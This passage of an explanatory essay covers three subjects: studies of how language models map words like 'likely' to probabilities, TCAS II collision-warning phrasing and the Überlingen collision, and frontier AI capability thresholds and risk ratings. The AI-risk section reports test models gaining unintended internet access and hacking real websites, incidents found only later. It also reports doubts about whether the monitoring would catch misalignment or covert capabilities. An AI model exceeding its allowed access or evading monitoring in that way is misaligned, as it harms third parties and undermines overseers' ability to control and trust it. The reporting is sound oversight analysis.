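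On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did. Models and people agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most on "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and about 37 among people. The human average is misleading because people tend to split into two groups, one that puts "possible" near zero and one that puts it near 50. Kent had complained about the word's double meaning in 1964.

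The models gave somewhat higher numbers than people for most of the other expressions. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, compared with 85 for people, which is closer to the 100 expected if the words were exact opposites. The gap between models and people looked about 2 points larger for negative words, but Petridis and colleagues regard this as only suggestive.

They see a practical danger in the higher numbers. If a medical chatbot writes that side effects are "unlikely", a patient may assume a lower probability than the chatbot assigns to the word and feel falsely reassured.

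The researchers then asked each model to explain its number. This usually made a model's answers more consistent from one attempt to the next, but it increased the differences between models. For agents built on different models, this does more harm than good. Each agent becomes more predictable to someone who has studied it, but an agent that assumes the others use a word as it does will make larger errors.

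Explanations sometimes made even a single model's answers less consistent. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave answers for "impossible" that ranged from near zero to 90%, because in some attempts it confused the two ends of the scale. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% after discussing how rarely the text of the question would occur. Several stronger models became less consistent on "possible", perhaps because they considered both of its meanings.

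These results come from a single wording of each question, with no sentence around the expression, and context may matter a good deal. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models gave the same expression a higher number when it came with a statement they treated as true. The effect was much larger than in people, though people's own opinions also seem to have affected how they read the IPCC's sentences.

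### From number to word and back

A model might give sensible numbers for words and still choose words badly. To check this, Petridis and colleagues gave a model a number and asked for a word or short phrase to describe it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. For example, the model might turn 70 into "likely" and then "likely" into 75.

error = |starting number − returned number| = |70 − 75| = 5

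They drew 30 starting numbers at random and ran each one five times, which made 150 trials per model.

A model that always returns 50 will be wrong by 25 on average. If it can return k evenly spaced numbers and always picks the closest one, the average error falls to 25 ÷ k. The table compares this unavoidable error with the actual errors of five models.

| Model | Different numbers returned | Minimum error | Actual error |
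|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

A person who always picked the correct word from the American intelligence scale, and always converted it back to the midpoint of its range, would have an average error of about 4.6. GPT-5.5 did about as well without being given a scale.

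Four small models did worse than they would have by always answering 50. The results for one of them, Mistral 7B, were indistinguishable from chance. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, although there were only a few families to compare.

A good score shows only that a model uses the words consistently. A model that used "likely" for 20% and "unlikely" for 80% in both directions would score well on this test but would badly mislead anyone else who relied on its words. The stronger models probably don't have such private meanings, since their numbers in the first experiment were close to people's.

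### When a model is "very likely" right

A forecaster can know what "likely" means and still use it at the wrong times. Forecasters are calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The Soviet bloc did not attack Yugoslavia in 1951, but this does not prove Kent's 65% wrong. To check his calibration, one would have to collect many of his estimates and count how often the events occurred.

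Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, did something similar for language models. They compiled the average numerical values people give to 115 expressions of uncertainty, drawing on earlier studies. Then they had models answer questions in mathematics, science and medicine and express their uncertainty with words from that list. Because the researchers knew the correct answers, they could calculate which value for each expression best predicted whether the model was right.

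The table shows some of the values for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a set of science questions.

| Expression | People's value | Value that fitted GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

On these questions, the fitted values indicate that an "I think" from GPT-4o is more trustworthy than a "very likely". Someone who relied on the human values would instead trust the "very likely" much more.

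The individual figures call for some caution. A value of zero for "likely" would literally mean that answers described as "likely" were never right. All of GPT-4o's published values are multiples of 1/31, from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that they are ranks or rescaled scores rather than the share of correct answers. The researchers fitted them to only 300 questions from each set and acknowledge that values for rare expressions are unstable.

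Duan and colleagues also tested the words together, measuring how often a correct answer received a higher confidence value than an incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5. With the values people assign to the words, GPT-4o scored 0.41 on a set of school mathematics problems, so a reader who took its words at face value would have done slightly worse than guessing. The score rose to about 0.6 with values fitted to GPT-4o's own record. But the human values worked better than guessing in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set that the researchers first tried.

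The two studies are compatible because they measured different abilities. Petridis and colleagues asked what number a word stands for, and most models answered roughly as people do. Duan and colleagues tested whether models used such words when the facts justified them. A model can do well on the first test and badly on the second, just as an analyst can memorise Directive 203 and still be a poor forecaster. The patient using the chatbot therefore faces two risks. The chatbot may mean something different by "unlikely" than the patient does, and it may be wrong about the side effects.

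Replacing the word with a number would deal only with the first risk. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Tanneru and colleagues, who found that the confidence scores that models generated were almost always near the maximum, whether or not the answer was right.

A program that receives many messages from the same agent could instead learn how often that agent's "very likely" claims have turned out to be true. Values that Duan and colleagues fitted to one model also worked fairly well for others, so the program might be able to start with values from one agent when it encounters another. But it would need questions with known answers, and there are very few of those for forecasts like the one on Yugoslavia.

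## Collision warnings between aircraft, pilots and controllers

TCAS II (Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System) is a device in airliners that tracks nearby aircraft and announces how to avoid a collision. Pilots who hear "Climb, climb" have to climb, whereas an intelligence analyst who calls an event "likely" leaves the reader to decide what to do. Regulators prescribe the wording of the TCAS II announcements and of what pilots then say to air traffic controllers.

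At least 25,000 aircraft have TCAS II, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, a European air traffic organisation. TCAS II implements an international standard called ACAS. The US Congress made the device compulsory for many aircraft after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986.

### Measuring danger in seconds

In 1956 the American scientist John Morrel proposed that collision warnings should depend on time rather than distance, since a fast jet five miles away is more urgent than a slow aircraft at the same distance. TCAS II follows his proposal. About once a second, it sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance and altitude from the replies. Then it estimates how long remains until the two aircraft are closest:

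time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

If two airliners at high altitude approach head-on at a combined 900 knots, the distance between them shrinks by a quarter of a nautical mile every second. At 12 nautical miles apart, they are 48 seconds from their closest approach, and TCAS II issues a traffic advisory. At 8.75 nautical miles, they are 35 seconds away, and it issues a resolution advisory, which prescribes a manoeuvre. TCAS II issues these warnings only if the aircraft are also close in altitude or about to be.

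Simple division fails when aircraft drift together slowly. At a closing speed of 30 knots and a distance of 1.25 miles, it gives 150 seconds, although a small turn could bring the aircraft together much sooner. TCAS II therefore subtracts a safety margin from the distance:

adjusted time = (distance − 1.1² ÷ distance) ÷ closing speed

This gives about 34 seconds, which is short enough for a resolution advisory. The adjustment makes little difference for the two airliners. The 1.1-mile margin applies at high altitude, and both the margin and the time limits are smaller nearer the ground.

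The main announcements are as follows.

| Announcement | What the pilots must do |
|---|---|
| "Traffic, traffic" | Look for the other aircraft and get ready, but do not manoeuvre |
| "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend" | Start the manoeuvre within 5 seconds |
| "Increase climb" or "Increase descent" | Climb or descend faster, starting within 2½ seconds |
| "Climb, climb NOW" or "Descend, descend NOW" | Reverse direction, starting within 2½ seconds |
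| "Level off, level off" | Stop climbing or descending |
| "Monitor vertical speed" | Keep out of the vertical speeds marked on the display |
| "Clear of conflict" | Return to the altitude and route the controller last approved |

TCAS II has no information about the controller's instructions or the autopilot's settings. If an aircraft climbs fast towards a level safely below another aircraft, it may issue an advisory even though the pilots were about to level off. In more than two-thirds of European cases, when the resolution advisory came, the aircraft still had the separation that controllers must maintain. Pilots must obey the advisory anyway, because they cannot reliably tell whether it is necessary.

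### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

An advisory to climb is useless if the other aircraft climbs too. Before a TCAS II unit chooses a direction, it checks for a message from the other aircraft's unit. If there is none, it picks the direction that best fits the positions of the two aircraft and sends a message that restricts the other unit's choice, such as "do not pass above". A unit that has already received such a message chooses the opposite direction. Each unit repeats its message at least once a second while the advisory lasts.

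Occasionally both units select the same direction at the same moment. Every aircraft has a unique 24-bit address, and the unit with the higher address then reverses its selection. This is the same problem as Lewis's cut-off telephone call, and the designers solved it with an arbitrary rule that every unit follows.

EUROCONTROL considers the usual term for this process, "coordination", misleading because the units do not negotiate. One announces its intention and the other complies.

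### What pilots say to controllers

Pilots do not report traffic advisories. If a resolution advisory makes them deviate from the controller's instructions, they must report it as soon as their workload allows, using set phrases. The controller's obligations are in a European rule published by the UK CAA, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*.

| Pilot's phrase | What the controller must do |
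|---|---|
| "TCAS RA" | Answer "Roger" and stop trying to change the aircraft's path |
| "Unable, TCAS RA" (after a contrary instruction) | Answer "Roger" and leave the aircraft to follow the advisory |
| "Clear of conflict, returning to…" | Acknowledge, or give a new instruction |
| "Clear of conflict, … resumed" | Acknowledge, and resume responsibility for separation |

If the pilots are still returning to the approved altitude, the controller becomes responsible again only after giving a new instruction that the pilots acknowledge.

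"TCAS RA" does not include the direction of the manoeuvre, which may change during the encounter and does not affect what the controller has to do. Someone can therefore act correctly on the phrase without knowing how the advisory was calculated. This is not true of a bare Value at Risk figure or the statement that a risk "is ALARP".

However, the controller has to hear the phrase in time. Controllers stop being responsible for separation as soon as an aircraft follows an advisory that departs from their instructions, even if they have not yet heard about it. Some countries automatically display advisories on controllers' screens, but there is no international procedure for using this information. The pilot's report also has to be clear. EUROCONTROL (2007) lists phrases that pilots have used instead, such as "We had a TCAS", which could mean that the manoeuvre is already over. Drozdowski,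 in *ACAS Bulletin 19*, describes a report that left a controller confused about his responsibilities.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 was taking 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. They were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich responsible for both aircraft was working alone while a colleague rested, a practice his employer had tolerated for years.

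BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | Controller begins an instruction to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | "Descend, descend" | Pilots start to descend; "Climb, climb" |
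| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction |
| 22 | "Increase descent" | |
| 13 | Crew reports "TCAS descent" | |
| 8 | | "Increase climb" |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. A copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that the device was calling for a climb. "He is guiding us down," answered the instructor in command, meaning the controller. The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back, which stopped the descent from getting steeper. A second later the controller repeated his instruction, and the pilot soon pushed forward again. The Boeing's pilots were following their own advisory to descend. Both aircraft descended about 1,100 feet and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

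When the controller began speaking, the Tupolev had received only a traffic advisory, so the crew was right to obey him. Seven seconds later, they had to abandon the manoeuvre they had just begun and follow a device's instruction over that of the person responsible for their safety. The controller did not know about either advisory at that point.

According to BFU, the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the danger too late and the Tupolev's crew continued to descend against the advisory. The bureau also blamed the management of the Swiss air traffic company and the rules for using TCAS, which it found "incomplete and partially contradictory". The rules came from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, national regulators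 and equipment makers had interpreted the rules differently because they were ambiguous.

Controllers had contradicted TCAS before the Überlingen collision. In January 2001 a controller near Yaizu, Japan, told a Boeing 747 to descend just as its TCAS unit called for a climb. The crew descended, and so did a DC-10 that was following its own advisory. The pilots swerved at the last moment, injuring 100 people but saving the 677 on board the two aircraft. Law was already preparing *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), a warning about poor responses to advisories, when the Überlingen collision happened. The bulletin's first case was a controller's instruction that contradicted an advisory.

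### Who takes precedence

Four months after the collision, the EUROCONTROL safety letter *Inappropriate Response to RAs Seriously Degrades ACAS Safety Benefits* (2002) said that pilots must follow a resolution advisory and report it, and that controllers must not intervene. By 2007 ICAO's procedures stated explicitly that pilots must follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. They now also forbid pilots to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

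Warnings about stalling, wind shear or hitting the ground take precedence over resolution advisories, which take precedence over the controller's instructions. Traffic advisories do not override anything. ICAO lets captains use their own judgement to avert a collision, and they may disregard an advisory that would endanger the aircraft. But according to American guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

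EUROCONTROL described a case in 2007 that resembled Überlingen but ended without a collision. A controller told one airliner to climb and another to descend, while their TCAS units gave the opposite instructions. Both crews followed TCAS and reported it, and the controller acknowledged the reports and gave no further instructions. The aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically and 1.6 nautical miles apart horizontally.

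Engineers also changed the software. Version 7.0, which both aircraft at Überlingen had, could reverse an advisory that was not working. But it could not do so if the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude, as happens when one crew disobeys and both aircraft descend together. EUROCONTROL's researchers found eight more such cases in European airspace in the five years after the collision.

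Version 7.1 of TCAS II checks whether each aircraft is following its advisory. If one is not, the software reverses the other crew's advisory with "Climb, climb NOW" or "Descend, descend NOW", and gives the crew that is not complying an advisory that matches what it is already doing. The software can do this from 10 seconds after the first advisory until 4 seconds before closest approach. At Überlingen, that would have left about 22 seconds in which to reverse the Boeing's descent.

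### From "adjust" to "level off"

Version 7.1 also removed a phrase that pilots kept misunderstanding. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant that they should climb or descend more slowly, but it did not include the word "slowly". Pilots had to reduce their vertical speed to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute and read the figure from a display, but some increased their vertical speed instead.

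Simplifying the TCAS announcements may have made this phrase less clear. An earlier version used "Reduce climb", which at least gave the direction of the change. Version 7.0 introduced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" as part of a simpler set.

A EUROCONTROL project found 15 cases in French airspace in 2004 and 2005 in which pilots did the opposite of what the phrase required. Drozdowski, in the bulletin that introduced version 7.1, reports up to 23 incorrect responses a year among the events EUROCONTROL analysed. These figures are counts of known cases, not error rates. According to IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, the phrase was used in up to two-thirds of all resolution advisories. Even pilots who correctly slowed their climb or descent sometimes flew through the altitude the controller had approved, which could set off another advisory.

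The replacement, "Level off, level off", always means reducing vertical speed to zero. EUROCONTROL's *"Level off, level off" RA* (2014) says that pilots must level off promptly and stay level until they hear "Clear of conflict" or another advisory. Levelling off is sometimes a stronger manoeuvre than the situation requires. The designers accepted this because pilots already knew the manoeuvre and the phrase had only one meaning. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, also cites clarity as the reason for the change.

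How much the new phrase helped is harder to determine. Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* used more than eight million simulated encounters, partly to test whether levelling off was safer. Simulations can compare the manoeuvres, but they rely on assumptions about how pilots will respond, so they cannot show whether pilots understand the words.

EUROCONTROL has since used radar recordings to measure how pilots respond. Eight seconds after a first advisory, pilots were following it correctly in 55% of cases. In the rest, the response was too weak, too strong, absent or in the wrong direction. The study left out "Monitor vertical speed", which requires no manoeuvre, and combined all other types of advisory, so it does not compare responses before and after the new phrase was introduced.

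In other EUROCONTROL data, "Level off" made up 64% of first advisories. If the mix was similar in the radar study, other types made up 36%. Even if pilots had mishandled all of those, that would explain only 36 of the 45 percentage points of faulty responses. The other 9 points would have to come from "Level off", so as a rough estimate, pilots mishandled at least one in seven of those advisories. Many of these pilots may have understood the phrase but reacted too slowly or too gently.

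Replacing "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" took years. The technical standards for version 7.1 appeared in 2008, but Europe did not require it on all the airliners concerned until December 2015, and ICAO's deadline was January 2017. In April 2025 many aircraft in American airspace could still fly with version 7.0, so some pilots may still hear the old phrase.

### The same words from a different calculation

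ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, removes another ambiguous phrase, "Maintain vertical speed, maintain". *Misinterpretation of TCAS RA Aural Annunciation Messages* includes it among the announcements that pilots have misunderstood. In ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, a crew that is already climbing and should continue hears "Climb, climb" instead.

The logic behind the announcements has changed more than the words. TCAS II applies fixed rules to the estimated time to closest approach. ACAS X uses a statistical model of how aircraft move and penalties for outcomes such as near-collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer works out in advance which action has the best expected result in each situation and stores the answers in a table. In flight, the system estimates the situation about once a second and looks up the action.

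Replacing TCAS II's logic with ACAS Xa's reduced resolution advisories from 1,624 to 638 in a European simulation of 12 million flight hours. TCAS II's logic left 4.9% of the collision risk that would exist with neither system, and ACAS Xa's left between 3.7% and 4.2%. "Climb, climb" requires the same action from pilots as before, although a different test now triggers it. The two systems can coordinate because both use the same kind of message to rule out a direction.

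European regulators approved ACAS Xa in March 2025, but a month later EUROCONTROL could not say when the first aircraft would use it there.

### An unusually favourable case

TCAS II has several advantages over a general-purpose AI agent. Its advisories concern only vertical movement, so a short list of phrases covers every manoeuvre. Four companies make the equipment, but regulators require them all to use the same collision avoidance logic, which always gives the same output for the same inputs. Two AI agents built on different language models are not guaranteed to give the same output. Pilots train repeatedly on what each phrase means. Both crews also want to avoid a collision, whereas a bank department can benefit from mislabelling a loss.

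Even with these advantages, people have been the less reliable part of the arrangement. At Überlingen, the two units issued opposite advisories as designed, but one crew did not follow its advisory. Airbus now offers an autopilot that flies the advisory automatically, and by September 2021 about a third of its A320-family and A330 aircraft were using it. Automating the response is less suitable for software agents when a person's approval is meant to catch the program's mistakes.

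## Capability levels and "systemic risk" in frontier AI

AI developers use capability levels to mark when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first set in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Legislators have added the terms "systemic risk" in the European Union and "catastrophic risk" in California. All of these apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Each AI developer writes its own thresholds and chooses its own tests, whereas makers of aircraft collision avoidance equipment must all use the same logic to decide when a pilot hears "Climb, climb".

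### From biosafety levels to named thresholds

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes work at one of four biosafety levels, each with its own precautions. Anthropic borrowed the idea for the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in its Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous capabilities, and ASL-3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse.

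One weakness of the analogy is that a laboratory usually knows which microbe it has and can look up the precautions, whereas a developer has to test a new model to find out what it can do, and the tests may miss something.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The model's *System card* lists evidence including trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, probing by outside experts, virology tasks, and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic applied the safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold, although the results did not prove that it had.

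In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and stopped specifying a series of future levels, which it now considered "overly rigid". ASL-3 is still the name of a set of protections, including access controls, security measures and classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content). The company also dropped its promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. Williams and Freund point out that an escape clause had always made the promise conditional.

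Another reason Anthropic gave was that it had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. The same problem arises with any label that burdens whoever applies it. Bank departments, for example, had an incentive to mislabel operational losses.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must also be in place during development. Google DeepMind calls all its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets an earlier alert threshold for each. It therefore uses "critical" even for its lowest capability threshold, whereas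 OpenAI reserves the word for the higher of its two.

### Three lines for biological weapons

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. The table compares CB-1 with OpenAI's High threshold from April 2025 and the first level for weapons in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework. *CB Threat Models* reproduces the definition of CB-1 used in the table.

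| | Anthropic: CB-1 | OpenAI: High | Google DeepMind: uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What they could do | Make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential, and deploy it | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
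| Compared with | Not specified in the definition | Tools available in 2021 | Reference scenarios |
| Main evidence | Trials with people, expert probing, laboratory knowledge tests | Automated tests, followed by deeper studies | Early warning tests, followed by further assessment |
| What follows | At least ASL-3 protections | Safeguards before release | A reviewed safety case before external launch |

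A model can cross one of these thresholds without crossing the others. One that teaches a biology graduate to produce a known toxin but doesn't help spread it could meet OpenAI's threshold, which concerns creating the threat, but not CB-1, which also requires deployment. A model that is useless to beginners but very helpful to a small, poorly funded team of trained biologists could cross only Google DeepMind's threshold, which refers to resources rather than training.

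How much a new model adds to novices' abilities also depends on the baseline. If free models already give novices the same help, the new model adds little to what they can do today but a lot to what they could do in 2021. OpenAI uses 2021 as a fixed baseline, so the threshold doesn't rise each time a dangerous capability becomes common.

The upper thresholds differ in a similar way. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, could make a regulated biological agent without human help. Such an agent may be well known, in which case CB-2 would not apply, no matter how little human help the model needed.

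In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes reached similar conclusions at about the same time. OpenAI first treated a product as High for biology in July 2025, two months after Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4. They differ much more on hacking. OpenAI paused parts of its Astra model's development in August 2026, and the headline in X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) attributes this to the model crossing the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic tests for the same skills and restricts access to them, but its scaling policy has no formal threshold for them, and so no level that corresponds to OpenAI's "Critical".

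### CB-1 and CB-2 in use

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities in the model's September 2026 system card. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 still fell short of CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

The safeguards depend on the user as well as the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

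Within Anthropic, the label "CB-1" is a convenient shorthand. The company released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same weapons protections as Claude Opus 5 because it treated both as CB-1 models. Outsiders learn less from the label because it describes what a model could do, not how its safeguards are working. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology. A week later the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Someone relying on the label would have noticed neither the cut nor the gap.

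Anthropic also revised the definition of CB-2 in May 2026. It used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams backed by experts. A model now has to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish, as ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the reason is that rare expert talent limits the development of novel weapons.

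ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new wording can affect whether a model is judged to have reached CB-2. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached it, even though it thought the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the old wording, that much help might have been enough. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz considers replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

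Anthropic has also handled uncertainty differently for CB-2 than it did for Opus 4. It admits some uncertainty about its judgment of Mythos 5.1, yet the official answer is "not crossed". The website gentic.news argues that such thresholds are biased towards that answer and proposes intermediate warning levels. It also notes that Anthropic added protections against both kinds of weapon to Mythos 5 anyway. The bias therefore did less damage than it might have, but only because Anthropic chose to do more than the label required.

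### What the legislators chose

In banking, systemic risk is the danger that one failure will spread through the financial system. The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the term for a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also significantly affect the European market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be able to spread at scale, but not necessarily through a chain of failing institutions.

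"High-impact" means at least as capable as the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the technology improves. To make the standard easier to apply, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though a developer can contest this. Developers of qualifying models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how. The code names four risks they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

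California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer to an operational definition. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

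| Hypothetical case | EU | California | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Not a frontier model | No rule based on training |
| A biological attack that kills 60 people | No fixed number of deaths | Above the limit of 50 | Below "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries |

Training compute is easy to count but a poor measure of danger. Two models trained with the same number of operations may differ greatly in their knowledge of virology, and a better training method can produce the same skill with fewer operations. The figure is best used to decide which developers must run the more difficult tests.

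Both laws leave much of the detail to the developers. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and it can rewrite its voluntary scaling policy more freely. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, one of which is that the compliance framework is the weaker of the two and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

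### What METR agreed to

Anthropic also rates the overall risk from its models in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July. One of its subjects is misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts on reasoning that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The report breaks the risk down as follows:

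risk = chance that misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Nobody can yet measure the three parts needed to produce a number this way, so Anthropic argues for its rating through eight main claims, such as that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that one kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". The overall rating was "low", which, unlike "SIL 3", does not stand for an agreed range of failure rates.

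The previous rating was "very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz reports that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents, which the company discovered only in a later review. He thinks this undermines the assurance that Anthropic's monitoring would notice a serious problem.

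METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, published its assessment of the rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the rating was right. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on some examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

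They also agreed for different reasons. Anthropic relied on its alignment tests and monitoring as well as on the limits of its models. The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. If the next model is much more capable and passes the same alignment tests, Anthropic could argue that much of its case still holds, but the reviewers would have lost their main reason for accepting the rating. Two parties can therefore agree on "low" in July and disagree sharply a few months later, even if they have changed their minds only about the model's abilities.

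The review describes itself as "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing.

A similar disagreement had already arisen over automated AI research. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's "very low" rating for Claude Opus 4.6 but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the rating only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

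The next review in that series, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgments are consistent because a warning threshold should trip before the risk becomes high, though a single label can blur the difference between them.

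The dispute partly concerned a factor of two. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a statement that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The 1.5% difference between 1.97 and 2 is surely smaller than the error in such an estimate. A threshold makes sense as a rule for action, but if a company reports only which side of it they are on, readers can't tell how close they are.

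### How wide is "safety"?

The meaning of "safety" is also disputed. The philosopher Laura Fearnley and the safety engineer Ibrahim Habli argue that it has widened in AI usage, an example of what psychologists call concept creep. Nick Haslam introduced that term in 2016 to describe how concepts of harm, such as trauma and bullying, expand to cover new kinds of cases and milder ones.

Earlier safety terms, such as ALARP and safety integrity levels, mainly concern death, injury and damage from work or equipment. Anthropic's standard "safety evaluations" for Mythos 5.1 also cover bias, users' wellbeing and violations of its usage policy. An engineer who hears that a model "passed its safety tests" may think of physical harm, though some of the tests checked for biased answers.

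A term this broad makes it harder to decide what evidence is relevant. Good results on bias are not evidence about weapons, but both could appear under the same heading. It also makes trade-offs harder to see. Blocking virology questions reduces one danger but may slow the development of a vaccine, so a person could describe either blocking or answering them as the safe choice.

Still, there is a good case for a broad term. People who lose a job or a loan because of a biased system suffer real harm, and a narrow definition may leave nobody in the company responsible for preventing that harm. The EU included fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk for similar reasons. Narrow terms can also miss harms that nobody intended. Anthropic's analysis of misalignment excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, but Mowshowitz argues that recent failures at OpenAI, which led to a hack of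 the AI company Hugging Face, consisted mostly of incidental harm.

Britain dealt with the problem by renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new name describes the institute's work more clearly, but the institute leaves those subjects to others. A broad term for the whole field does little harm if people use narrower ones, such as CB-1, to make decisions.

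### Competing scales or a common one

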